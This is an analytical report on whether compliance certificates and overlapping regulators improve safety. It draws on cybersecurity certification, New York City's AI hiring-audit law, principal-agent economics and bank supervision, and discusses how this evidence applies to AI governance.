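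Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified holders of the same cyber insurance policy, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), citing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC has since reported 92%, based on data from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister presented the higher figure as proof that the scheme works.

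The lower claims among certificate holders are some evidence that certification works, but not proof, because organisations that seek certificates may be more careful to begin with. Comparing holders of the same policy rules out differences in insurance cover but not differences in the customers. Scheme members told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the controls without the certificate. If so, the certificate did little to reduce claims, although the evaluators suspected that members were overconfident. Members were also more worried about attacks than organisations that had never been certified, scoring 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7. This worry could be a reason they joined or a result of what they learned.

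However, a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues found that the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with when the controls were absent. So the controls work when organisations apply them. The certificate probably does reduce claims, though by less than 80%.

Companies that had little choice about getting certified would make a better test. About 35% of members said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. If their claims also fell sharply, selection would be a weaker explanation. The published figures don't separate these companies from volunteers, or the basic certificate from the tested one.

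Evidence from supply chains has the same weakness. The wealth management firm St. James's Place required its partner businesses to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, and the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports roughly 80% fewer security incidents since then. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that drop the certificate caused. In Pye Tait's survey, only 8% of members had noticed fewer incidents after using the scheme to manage their suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to tell.

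The survey does suggest that a certificate obtained for outside reasons can lead to real work. Contracts were the most common motive, but 76% of members said they had since taken security measures beyond the five controls. These answers were self-reported, and the evaluators could not draw a random sample of members.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security and is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. The evidence on whether certification to it prevents breaches is poor. A thesis by Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, but a sample made up of breaches can't show how often certified organisations avoid them. Other research, such as *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), examines how share prices react when a company earns a certificate. Investors see the same certificate as customers do, so their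 reaction can't separate a well-run security programme from one that is only well documented.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only AI audit law with a few years of history. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months of enforcement.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers call the lack of an audit at the other 95% or so "null compliance", because it may mean a breach, a lawful exemption or no tool at all. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase the city defines narrowly in its rules.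 Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, and the public can't see how much weight recruiters give to a score.

The exemption can also become box-ticking. Suppose the logistics company adopts a written policy that the tool's score is one factor among several and never the most important. If recruiters follow the policy, the law does not apply and the company has done nothing wrong. If they keep working down the ranking as before, the company needs an audit, and the policy only hides that. Someone searching the company's website could not tell which was happening.

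The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. His staff found 17 cases of possible non-compliance at 32 companies where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department struggled most where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants then don't know there is anything to complain about.

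Given the 17 cases, plain non-compliance probably accounts for some of the missing audits. Under the formula above, an employer that expects the city to overlook it has little to lose by publishing nothing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If enforcement improves, some employers that now do nothing may commission the cheapest audit that satisfies the city.

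The existing audits leave room for box-ticking. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above the federal four-fifths mark. This may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results dropped their tools or published nothing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits of the same tool could therefore rest on quite different work.

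The rules also allow an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, provided that each employer relying on it has contributed its own data or has not yet used the tool. In the earlier example, the logistics company's own impact ratio for women was 0.77. Suppose its 1,000 applicants were pooled with 9,000 from other employers, among whom the tool scored half the men and half the women above the median. If the proportions of men and women were the same in both groups, the pooled ratio would be about 0.98. The company could lawfully publish that figure, which would hide the disparity among its own applicants.

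Audits are also becoming a product. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the auditing firm Eticas, describe how they built software to automate the tests that the city requires. They also found problems with the law's data requirements, its choice of metrics and the groups it covers. Automation makes honest compliance cheaper and calculation errors less likely. But if many employers buy the same software, they will all skip the tests it omits. Waldman has the same worry about privacy vendors.

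So far, no published study appears to compare AI failures at organisations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The security evidence suggests that box-ticking is more likely when a standard covers policies than when it requires specific controls. Cyber Essentials requires a few specific controls, and someone can check whether a firewall is on. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly covers policies and procedures, which leaves more room for a gap between documents and practice. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness, because developers write the safety framework that the auditor holds them to.

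### What several overseers add

Box-ticking needs only one regime. Whether a second makes it worse depends on whether the new overseer looks for itself.

Consider the bank again, now with all five of its overseers asking about the fairness tests. Suppose each makes its own check, independently of the others, with a 10% chance of noticing that the tests never happened. The chance that at least one notices is:

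1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The expected loss rises to about $205,000, which is more than the $180,000 the bank saves by skipping the tests, so box-ticking is no longer profitable. But if all five accept one auditor's report, which saves money, the chance of detection stays at 10% and box-ticking is as profitable as before.

Certification can become box-ticking in card payments, where a shop's bank, its scanning company and the card council are all supposed to care about the shop's security. If the bank relies on the scanning company's certificate, and nobody checks whether that company is too lenient, the three together provide no more scrutiny than one remote scan.

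More standards mean more forms, and staff who face five questionnaires will probably write one set of answers and adapt it. The more often they reuse an answer, the less likely anyone is to check whether it is still true. Heavy paperwork may also leave less time for testing.

On the other hand, separate regimes can cover each other's gaps. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. To get the second certificate, they would have had to check basic protections that the more elaborate standard had not secured. The sample is small, and the survey did not track whether joining the second scheme closed the gap.

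None of these studies directly tests the effect of several regimes at once. Stevens and colleagues examined three standards separately and deliberately ignored protections that other rules might supply. Rahaman and colleagues tested certification under one standard. Angst and colleagues noted that hospitals face many outside pressures but did not compare hospitals with more and fewer of them. The New York findings concern a single law. So there is good evidence that certificates can be empty under one regime, but almost none on whether adding regimes makes them emptier.

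Several regimes may at least make a false record harder to keep up, because the company's statements to each have to agree. The logistics company might tell New York City that its tool needs no audit because the score carries little weight, but write in its German data protection assessment that recruiters interview applicants in order of rank. Either statement could pass alone, but they can't both be true. But New York's inspectors would not normally see the German assessment, and the German authority has no reason to read the company's New York policies. A lawyer for a rejected applicant in Illinois or California is the person most likely to hold both documents, because they can demand them in a lawsuit.

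## Do overlapping requirements take effort away from safety work?

Overlapping rules can make a bank less safe, even if it answers all its overseers honestly, when the people who write the answers would otherwise have been testing its models. Regulated firms often make this complaint. Whether they are right depends on how much useful work each extra hour of compliance displaces, which few people have tried to measure.

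### Why documents can push out testing

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic account of the problem. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. Rewarding one task makes people work harder on it but draws their attention away from the others. For example, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a flat wage can therefore be better than a bonus for the measurable part of the job.

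In the bank, documentation is the measurable task. An overseer can check that the file on the loan-screening model is complete and up to date, but would find it much harder to tell whether a validator spent a week searching for unusual applications that the model gets wrong or looked for an hour and found nothing.

Suppose that testing earns no reward at all, and that overseers measure documentation accurately. The model then gives a simple rule:

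best reward for an hour of documentation = value of that hour − displacement rate × value of an hour of testing

The displacement rate is the number of testing hours lost for each hour added to documentation. If an hour of documentation is worth $100 to the public, an hour of testing is worth $150 and the rate is 0.5, the best reward for an hour of documentation is $25. At a rate of 0.8, it is −$20, so the overseer should not encourage documentation. The rate can also be negative. For example, requiring a written test plan may make testing quicker, in which case the overseer should reward the plan at more than its own value.

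Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A bank could hire people to write files and leave the testing to its validators. That would help, but the writers would still have to ask the validators what they had found, and both groups would compete for the same budget.

### When each overseer rewards its own measure

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, extended this kind of analysis to several principals who influence one agent without consulting each other, such as government agencies with separate, narrow mandates overseeing the same firm. Because each principal can offset what the others offer, the combined incentives bring about the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but that action may be the wrong one. They found that a lack of coordination generally makes the outcome worse when hidden behaviour would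 cause losses even if the principals cooperated fully. The quality of a bank's testing is hidden in this way, so coordination between its overseers should matter.

Theory is less clear about what goes wrong. Dixit (1997), in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, applied common agency to public bodies, whose overseers want different things. Each overseer gains when the organisation attends to its concern and loses when the organisation attends to another's, so their incentives partly cancel out and the overall pressure on the organisation is weak. On that account, a bank with five overseers would try less hard at everything if it gained a sixth.

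That cancelling happens only if each overseer sees and responds to what the bank does for the others. AI overseers mostly see only their own evidence. Each can press for its own file, and none is responsible for the testing that the five files displace. In the example above, an overseer that ignored lost testing would reward documentation at $100 an hour instead of the best rate of $25. A single overseer with an equally narrow mandate would make the same mistake, so having several overseers matters mainly because it divides responsibility for the whole.

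Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, modelled two regulators of one company. The regulators can monitor the company's conduct or hold it to a cost target, and its managers can put effort into cutting costs or into diverting money to themselves. When the regulators do not fully coordinate, they monitor more and set looser targets, and the managers put less effort into cutting costs. The closest parallel in AI would be a deployer that faces more inspections of its records and less pressure over its error rates.

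Caro Burnett and Carrasco also give a reason to keep both regulators: two monitors are more likely than one to find evidence of misconduct. In their main example, managers diverted less money under two regulators that monitored independently than under one. They diverted more when the two coordinated their monitoring but not their payments. Partial coordination can therefore be worse than none, at least for this kind of misconduct.

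Another model, *Incentives in Common Agency*, suggests that overseers could avoid much of the problem by making their monitoring depend on results. For example, if results on the documented task are good, they might inspect the testing and reward the agent if that is good too. The agent would then gain from doing both tasks well. This result depends on an assumption about how quickly the agent becomes less averse to risk as it gets richer, which would be hard to check for a bank.

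### Where the saved hours go

A hypothetical team of ten people handles both compliance and model testing, and works 20,000 hours a year in total. Complying with each of five regimes would take 1,500 hours, including 900 on tasks common to all five, such as describing the system and its data. Handling each regime separately would take 5 × 1,500 = 7,500 hours, or 37.5% of the team's time. Doing the common tasks only once would reduce this to 900 + 5 × 600 = 3,900 hours, or 19.5%.

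The saving is 3,600 hours, but the team still spends 2,400 hours more than it would under one regime, because each regime also requires 600 hours of work that the others don't. A single rulebook with all the same requirements would need those hours too, so saving them would mean dropping requirements.

What the saving does for safety depends on what happens to the team.

| | Five regimes handled separately | Common part done once, team kept | Common part done once, team cut |
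|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 20,000 | 20,000 | 16,400 |
| Compliance | 7,500 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Testing and other work | 12,500 | 16,100 | 12,500 |
| Compliance as a share of the total | 37.5% | 19.5% | 23.8% |

If the team stays the same size, testing and other work grow by 29%. If the finance department cuts the equivalent of 1.8 posts, that work doesn't grow at all, even though the share of time spent on compliance falls sharply. That share is a poor guide to safety, although it is the figure most often requested in surveys.

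When compliance paperwork gets cheaper, a bank that can hire freely has little reason to put the saving into testing. It already pays for testing up to the point where another hour would cost more than the bank expects to gain, and the saving doesn't change that. When a new regime takes effect, the bank hires people to deal with it and testing continues as before. The displacement rate is therefore zero whether compliance work grows or shrinks.

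Saved hours are more likely to reach testing when the team's size is fixed, for example by an annual headcount limit or a shortage of people who know how to test models. The displacement rate is then close to one, meaning that each hour of duplicate compliance work takes about an hour away from testing. The saved hours must also belong to people who can test models, so sparing a lawyer from answering the same question five times doesn't add time for testing.

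If a firm says new rules took its staff away from security, that suggests it didn't budget for enough staff to handle those rules, or that the new hires couldn't do the work they were meant to take over.

### What security chiefs say

The best-known evidence that overlapping rules do harm comes from cybersecurity. In 2023, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked whether the cost of compliance left gaps in security. Its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) reports 86 responses, covering 11 of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. Many came from membership bodies, and the respondents together represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organisations.

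The summary's first key finding is that a lack of harmonisation harms security and raises costs. Many respondents reported that spending to comply with several regimes for the same risk had caused a "net reduction in programmatic cybersecurity spending". If so, the displacement rate was well above zero. But the summary gives no amounts, and the office said that its summaries of the comments did not represent its own views.

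The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, said that many security chiefs in the financial sector spend "30 to upwards of 50 percent" of their time on regulatory compliance. The figure comes from a single respondent and is not an average. It also doesn't show that the engineers who find and fix weaknesses lose the same share of their time, since dealing with regulators is part of a security chief's job.

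Most of the respondents also had a stake in the answer, because they were regulated organisations or groups that speak for them. The R Street Institute's *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* sorted the 86 responses into 35 from trade associations, 21 from critical infrastructure organisations, 15 from cybersecurity organisations, nine from consultancies and six from technology companies. CTIA, the wireless industry association, complained that differing rules divert resources to "checking the box", and in the same response urged Congress to override state cybersecurity rules.

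Firms that complain about overlapping requirements have an interest in the outcome, but they can still be right, and those that suffer breaches have their own reasons to want good security. The Aerospace Industries Association wrote that its members wanted fewer repeated audits, not reduced security measures. But the hours that firms report spending on compliance are not a measure of harm, since some of that time goes to installing protections that a good security team would have chosen anyway.

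R Street, a free-market think tank, found that most respondents preferred rules tailored to each sector, whereas the cyber office wanted a common baseline for all sectors. Sector rules might suit a power company, but a cloud provider that serves banks, hospitals and federal agencies would still have to satisfy several sets of rules.

### Four federal agencies and the states

Better evidence comes from state governments, which have to protect data that federal agencies share with them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the security rules of four of these agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2020): the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA).

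| Agency | Requirements compared | Set a different value from at least one other agency | Appeared in no other agency's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 281 | 139 (49%) | 54 (19%) |
| FBI | 118 | 72 (61%) | 24 (20%) |
| IRS | 220 | 131 (60%) | 5 (2%) |
| SSA | 61 | 48 (79%) | 3 (5%) |

Most of GAO's examples of "conflicting parameters" are inconsistencies that a state could resolve by following the strictest rule, though people often quote the range of 49% to 79% as if the rules contradicted each other. CMS wanted states to keep audit records for ten years, the IRS for seven, the SSA for three and preferably seven, and the FBI for one. Locking users out after three failed logins within two hours would apparently satisfy all four agencies' lockout rules. GAO also examined only controls for which each agency has to set its own value, so the percentages would probably be lower for the agencies'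 complete rulebooks.

The differences still cost the states money. GAO surveyed the security chiefs of the states and territories, and 50 responded. At least 34 of the 46 who answered a question about the effects of the differences reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and equipment costs. One state had to run several separate computing environments to meet the different requirements.

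Repeated assessments added to the cost. None of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the other three. States said that different agencies asked them similar questions about passwords and network configurations in separate interviews. Twenty-four states estimated that they had spent between $43.8 million and $67 million on at least 188 assessments from 2016 to 2018, an average of roughly $600,000 to $930,000 a year for each state.

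One state official told GAO that dealing with differences between requirements left officials less able to focus on their main job of securing the state's data. State officials have less reason than a trade association to exaggerate, though they too would like fewer inspections. The comment is direct testimony that compliance takes effort away from security, but it is only one comment, and GAO did not ask states in its survey what work they had left undone or whether they had suffered more breaches as a result.

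### What happened when the rules moved closer

By 2025 GAO had closed 11 of its 12 recommendations as implemented. Three of the four agencies, the FBI, the IRS and the SSA, had revised their rules to match federal technical guidance more closely, while CMS was still rewriting its requirements. The IRS now also considers whether another agency's assessment can replace part of its own.

This was a good opportunity to find out whether state security teams used any time they saved to improve security. In its follow-up notes, GAO says only that the changes "potentially reduced" the burden on states, and gives no figures for staff hours before and after.

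Progress across the whole federal government has been slower. In June 2024 Harry Coker, then the National Cyber Director, announced a pilot for one part of the country's critical infrastructure, in which one regulator would accept another's findings. He asked Congress for legislation to bring all the agencies together and warned that the general trend was towards more fragmentation.

In a mid-2025 analysis on Mondaq, a law firm found little relief so far from overlapping requirements. It cited a 2023 count of 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies, with seven more proposed. Congress had passed a law in 2022 partly to create one main route for such reports, but critics in Congress and industry thought the draft rules went too far, and the final rules missed their October 2025 deadline. In June 2025 two senators, one from each party, reintroduced a bill to create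 a common baseline and let regulators recognise each other's findings. An earlier version had failed in the previous Congress, and the firm expected that even if the new one passed, most of its benefits would take years.

### When compliance improved security

Studies of American hospitals offer a check on the firms' account because they looked at breaches as well as effort. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and security affect each other. Compliance improved security in hospitals with less developed security operations and made no detectable difference in the others. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, an article from a risk consultancy, describes the same pattern, saying that mandates such as the federal health privacy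 law helped the worst hospitals, while organisations that maintained and regularly updated a security plan got far more from their spending.

Compliance had little good security work to displace in a hospital with poor security. In a hospital with a capable team, the required work may have repeated what the team already did or replaced something about as useful.

A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), examined a promise similar to a certificate. The federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested that they used them properly, which included analysing their security risks. The study matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not. Breaches by outsiders fell at first among the attesting hospitals but did not keep falling the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later declined.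 Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders. The new work may have distracted staff and caused the temporary rise in accidents, but staff could also have been getting used to new systems or reporting more of their mistakes.

Security investments also seem to work better when hospitals choose to make them. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* summarises a study of 2,386 hospitals over five years, which found that investments made in advance were followed by fewer security failures than those made in response to a breach. The same research found that outside pressure weakened the benefit of investing in advance. A rule can therefore raise security spending but achieve less per dollar than if the hospital had chosen for itself. That is a milder problem than crowding out, because the hospital may not have spent the money otherwise.

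All these hospitals faced broadly the same federal rules, so the studies provide little evidence about the effect of a second or third regime. They also measured breaches rather than staff time. But they are evidence against the strongest version of the firms' complaint, that compliance work always harms security more than it helps.

### What carries over to AI

There is much less evidence on AI. The European high-risk duties have not started, so any estimate of the staff time they need is still a forecast. Surveying AI governance teams about how much of their week they spend on compliance would repeat the weakness of the 30 to 50% figure unless the teams also reported what they had stopped doing.

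So far, some AI rules have probably taken too little effort to take much away from safety work. Many New York employers ignored or avoided the city's audit law and spent almost nothing on it.

As more duties take effect, the amount of effort they take away from safety work should vary with the kind of system. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with whether customers later repaid their loans, so its overseers can ask for results as well as documents. An assistant that answers customers' questions in free text can fail in many more ways, and outsiders have difficulty judging a search for those failures. Overseers therefore rely more on documents when they check the assistant, so compliance should take more effort away from testing it. The Federal Reserve's guidance on validating models excludes generative AI, which leaves the bank's validators with less official support when they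 ask for time to test such an assistant.

The effect should also differ between deployers. The bank already has a validation team, and if it can't hire more validators, a sixth questionnaire could well reduce the testing they do. The logistics company may never have compared how its hiring tool scores men and women until New York required an audit. For that company, the audit is itself safety work, and if it were dropped to save hours, nobody would make that comparison.

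## What happens when several financial regulators oversee the same firm?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from studies of one regime at a time, or from asking firms how several regimes affect them. Banking offers better evidence because American banks have had several supervisors for generations and publish detailed accounts every quarter, so economists can check what happened under each supervisor. Economists in this field also produced the one study that measures regulatory overlap directly, although it covers listed companies in every industry.

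### Measuring how many agencies a firm answers to

In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova examined American listed companies from 1995 to 2019. They call regulation fragmented when several federal agencies oversee a single issue. The detailed figures below come from their December 2022 draft, and the published estimates may differ somewhat.

The researchers started with the Federal Register, the government's daily publication, in which agencies must print their rules, draft rules and notices. Software sorted almost 784,000 of these documents into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, the researchers then calculated what share of the words each agency had written:

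fragmentation of a topic = 1 − the sum of each agency's share, squared

If one agency wrote everything, the score is 0. If one agency wrote 75% and another wrote 25%, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or about 0.38. That is close to the score for nuclear materials, one of the least fragmented topics. Freedom of information, which dozens of agencies deal with, scored 0.95.

The researchers measured each company's exposure by running the same software on its annual report and averaging the topic scores, weighted by how much of the report concerned each topic. A company that devoted 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% to one scoring 0.4 would score 0.70. Wells Fargo averaged 0.87 and the hospital chain HCA 0.73. Banks deal with relatively few topics, but many agencies regulate each one.

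Word counts measure oversight indirectly, so the researchers also checked which agencies mentioned each company by name in the Federal Register. When a company's score rose, a wider range of agencies mentioned it. The range of agencies that companies mentioned in their own reports did not clearly rise with the score, except in finance.

### What fragmentation costs

The table shows what followed, a year later, when a company's fragmentation score rose by one standard deviation (about 0.03).

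| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs, as a share of assets | Up about 1 percentage point, from an average of about 27% |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down about 1 percentage point |
| Sales growth | Down about 4 percentage points |
| Growth in assets | Down more than 5 percentage points |
| Companies newly listing in the same line of business | 0.67 fewer |
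| Listed competitors in total | 6.1 fewer |

Companies also hired more staff relative to their assets. The published version adds that small firms became more likely to leave their industry, which suggests that the cost of answering to another agency doesn't shrink in proportion to a firm's size. A later study, described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, also found that fragmentation was associated with higher overhead and slower asset growth.

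These estimates nearly separate the effect of having several overseers from the effect of having more rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for the amount of regulation, measured by the number of words on each topic, and for the number of topics each company dealt with. They compared each company with itself over time and with others in the same industry in the same year. Fragmentation was still associated with lower productivity, while the amount of regulation had no clear effect on it.

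No experiment assigned companies to more or fewer agencies. A company's score also depends on what it writes about itself, so it can change because the business changed. The results were similar when the researchers dropped companies that had switched industry, changed their number of business segments, or grown or shrunk by more than 20% in a year. They also looked for sudden jumps in a topic's fragmentation, which would have given more convincing evidence, but found none large enough.

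The growth figures need the most caution. In the raw data, sales grew 9.5% a year at the most fragmented fifth of companies and 12.9% at the least fragmented fifth, a gap of 3.4 points. The two groups are about three standard deviations apart in fragmentation, so the estimate in the table would imply a gap of about 12 points. The statistical adjustments therefore change the result substantially.

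To find out why fragmentation is costly, the researchers separated documents that several agencies wrote together from the roughly 80% that one agency wrote alone. Agencies that write a rule together are unlikely to contradict each other, so any remaining cost should come mostly from dealing with more than one agency. For companies that dealt mainly with jointly written topics, fragmentation's effect on overhead was about a fifth smaller and its effect on profitability was about half as large. The researchers conclude that inconsistency costs more than redundancy, though redundancy also has a cost.

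That is plausible, but it is an inference from who signed the documents, and nobody compared the rules for inconsistencies. Agencies that write rules together may also share inspections, or choose to cooperate on easier topics.

Keeping up with the agencies' activity was also costly. Notices of hearings, meetings and enforcement make up 44% of the Register's words, and fragmentation measured from these notices alone was associated with higher overhead. AI deployers that track draft rules in several states probably pay a similar cost before any duty applies to them.

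The study can't show whether the public was safer, because higher overhead would look the same in a company's accounts whether it paid for better protection or duplicate forms. Kalmenovitz and colleagues accept that their findings do not settle whether federal regulation works. They did find that companies spent less on lobbying as fragmentation rose, which could be good for the public if it means agencies are harder to influence when there are several of them. But the researchers' summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation* reports that officials were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into topics outside its core expertise, so some of the overlap may have more to do with careers than with safety.

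### Two examiners for the same bank

Two regulators can apply the same rules differently. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American state-chartered banks in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). These banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which by law take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. Both supervisors rate a bank's soundness from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest).

Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank, and neither they nor the bank chooses whose turn it is. Any systematic difference in the bank's ratings between turns must therefore come from the examiners. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits.

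The researchers attributed the gap to how much weight supervisors gave the local economy and, to some extent, to the resources supervisors had. Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 draft had suggested that industry influence explained some of the gap, but the published article found no support for self-interest, such as officials hoping for jobs at the banks they supervised.

Agarwal and colleagues found that banks failed more often, and repaid less of the government's aid, where state supervisors were lenient compared with federal ones. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the rating gap, because lenient states may also have had riskier housing markets, while the rotation rules out differences between banks as the cause of the gap. Two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks when they circulated the first draft, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012),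 the state officials' association, sent them comments on it.

Critics and defenders of a second overseer can both use these results. For critics, a bank's rating depends partly on whose turn it is, and its managers have to adjust to standards that tighten and loosen. For defenders, the second examiner catches what the first lets pass. Suppose a lenient examiner spots a hidden problem 30% of the time and a tough one 60% of the time. Over two examinations, the chance that at least one finds it is:

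- two lenient examinations: 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%
- one of each: 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72%
- two tough examinations: 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

Adding a second overseer is better than leaving a firm with only a lenient one, but replacing the lenient overseer with a tough one would help more. Legislators who create a single overseer can't be sure whether it will be lenient or tough.

Having two regulators does not guarantee that either will act. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites Washington Mutual, whose 2008 collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation found that poor coordination between the bank's two federal regulators made the collapse worse.

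### Several capital rules, one of which binds

Capital rules limit how much of a bank's lending it can fund with borrowed money. Large banks must meet several of these rules at once, and the one that requires the most capital, called the binding rule, shapes their choices.

In a simplified example, one rule requires a bank to hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and another requires 5% of its total assets. Risk weighting counts corporate loans at full value and government bonds at zero. Two banks each have $100 billion in assets.

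| | Bank with riskier assets | Bank with safer assets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | $70 billion | $30 billion |
| Capital needed under the risk-weighted rule | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Capital needed under the unweighted rule | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Extra capital for another $100 million of corporate loans | $10 million | $5 million |
| Extra capital for another $100 million of government bonds | None | $5 million |

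Under the same two rules, the riskier bank has a reason to buy bonds and the safer bank has a reason to make corporate loans. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2017), in *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*, argue that regulators should combine the requirements into one wherever possible, because otherwise different banks must hold different amounts of capital for the same activity.

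Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, made a different case for simplicity in the 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*, written with Vasileios Madouros. The international capital rules had grown from 30 pages in the first version to more than 600 in the third. Yet a simple unweighted capital ratio had predicted which large banks would fail in the financial crisis better than the risk-weighted one. Haldane argued that detailed rules fit past events too closely and cope badly with new ones. The usual reply is that a simple ratio used alone encourages banks to hold riskier assets, since doing so requires no extra capital. That is a reason to keep a second rule even though it will often have no effect.

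The same logic applies to AI duties that differ only in degree. Suppose the imaginary bank's certificate auditor expects a yearly check of the loan-screening model's accuracy, its own policy requires one every quarter, and the retail chain's contract requires one every month. The contract, as the strictest requirement, determines how often the bank tests. A new law requiring a check twice a year would add paperwork but no testing, while losing the retailer's business could cut testing by two-thirds. The number of regimes the bank faces is therefore a poor guide to how often it tests.

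The parallel with AI standards is limited because a dollar of capital counts towards every capital ratio at once, while a test report satisfies a second overseer only if that overseer accepts it.

### When fear of penalties produces useless reports

Banks must report transactions that they suspect of involving crime, and American authorities received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explained how heavy penalties can make this system work worse. A bank pays if it fails to report a crime, but pays almost nothing for reporting an innocent customer. It therefore files a report whenever:

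chance that the transaction is criminal × penalty for missing it > cost of filing

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $200, and the bank handles 1,000 transactions with a 10% chance of being criminal and 50,000 with a 0.5% chance. If the penalty for failing to report a criminal transaction is $20,000, the bank reports only the first group, and about 100 of its 1,000 reports involve crime. If the penalty rises to $200,000, the bank reports everything, and about 350 of its 51,000 reports involve crime. If investigators can examine only 5,000 reports and can't tell which are serious, they will find about 34 crimes, compared with about 100 before.

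Takáts found American data consistent with this account, and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. Regulators have since tried to reduce the work in other ways. In October 2025, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau and the federal bank regulators told banks that they don't have to record their reasons each time they decide not to file a report, and that a transaction just under the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold is not suspicious for that reason alone.

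Having several overseers can make the problem worse if each can impose its own penalty for the same failure. In 2024 the Justice Department, a Treasury bureau and two bank regulators imposed about $3 billion in penalties on TD Bank for weak money-laundering controls. TD's failures were serious, but compliance officers at other banks could also conclude that they should report more.

AI incident rules could lead to the same behaviour. A frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in New York or Illinois risks a fine, but it loses almost nothing by filing a report that turns out to be trivial. Few reports would be trivial if the legal definition of an incident is narrow, but if it is vague, lawyers will probably advise reporting. Language models also make reports easier to write, which makes filing worthwhile in more cases, though they could help overseers sort through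 the reports.

### The guidance on a bank's AI models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with national charters, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk of faulty models. American banks managed that risk under SR 11-7 for 15 years. Some banks seem to have read the guidance as a rule. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

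The Federal Reserve's revised guidance of April 2026 replaced SR 11-7 but kept the idea of "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough standing to force changes examine a model critically. It also discourages duplicated work within the bank, so internal auditors should generally check that validation is rigorous without repeating it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) issued the same guidance to national banks and withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

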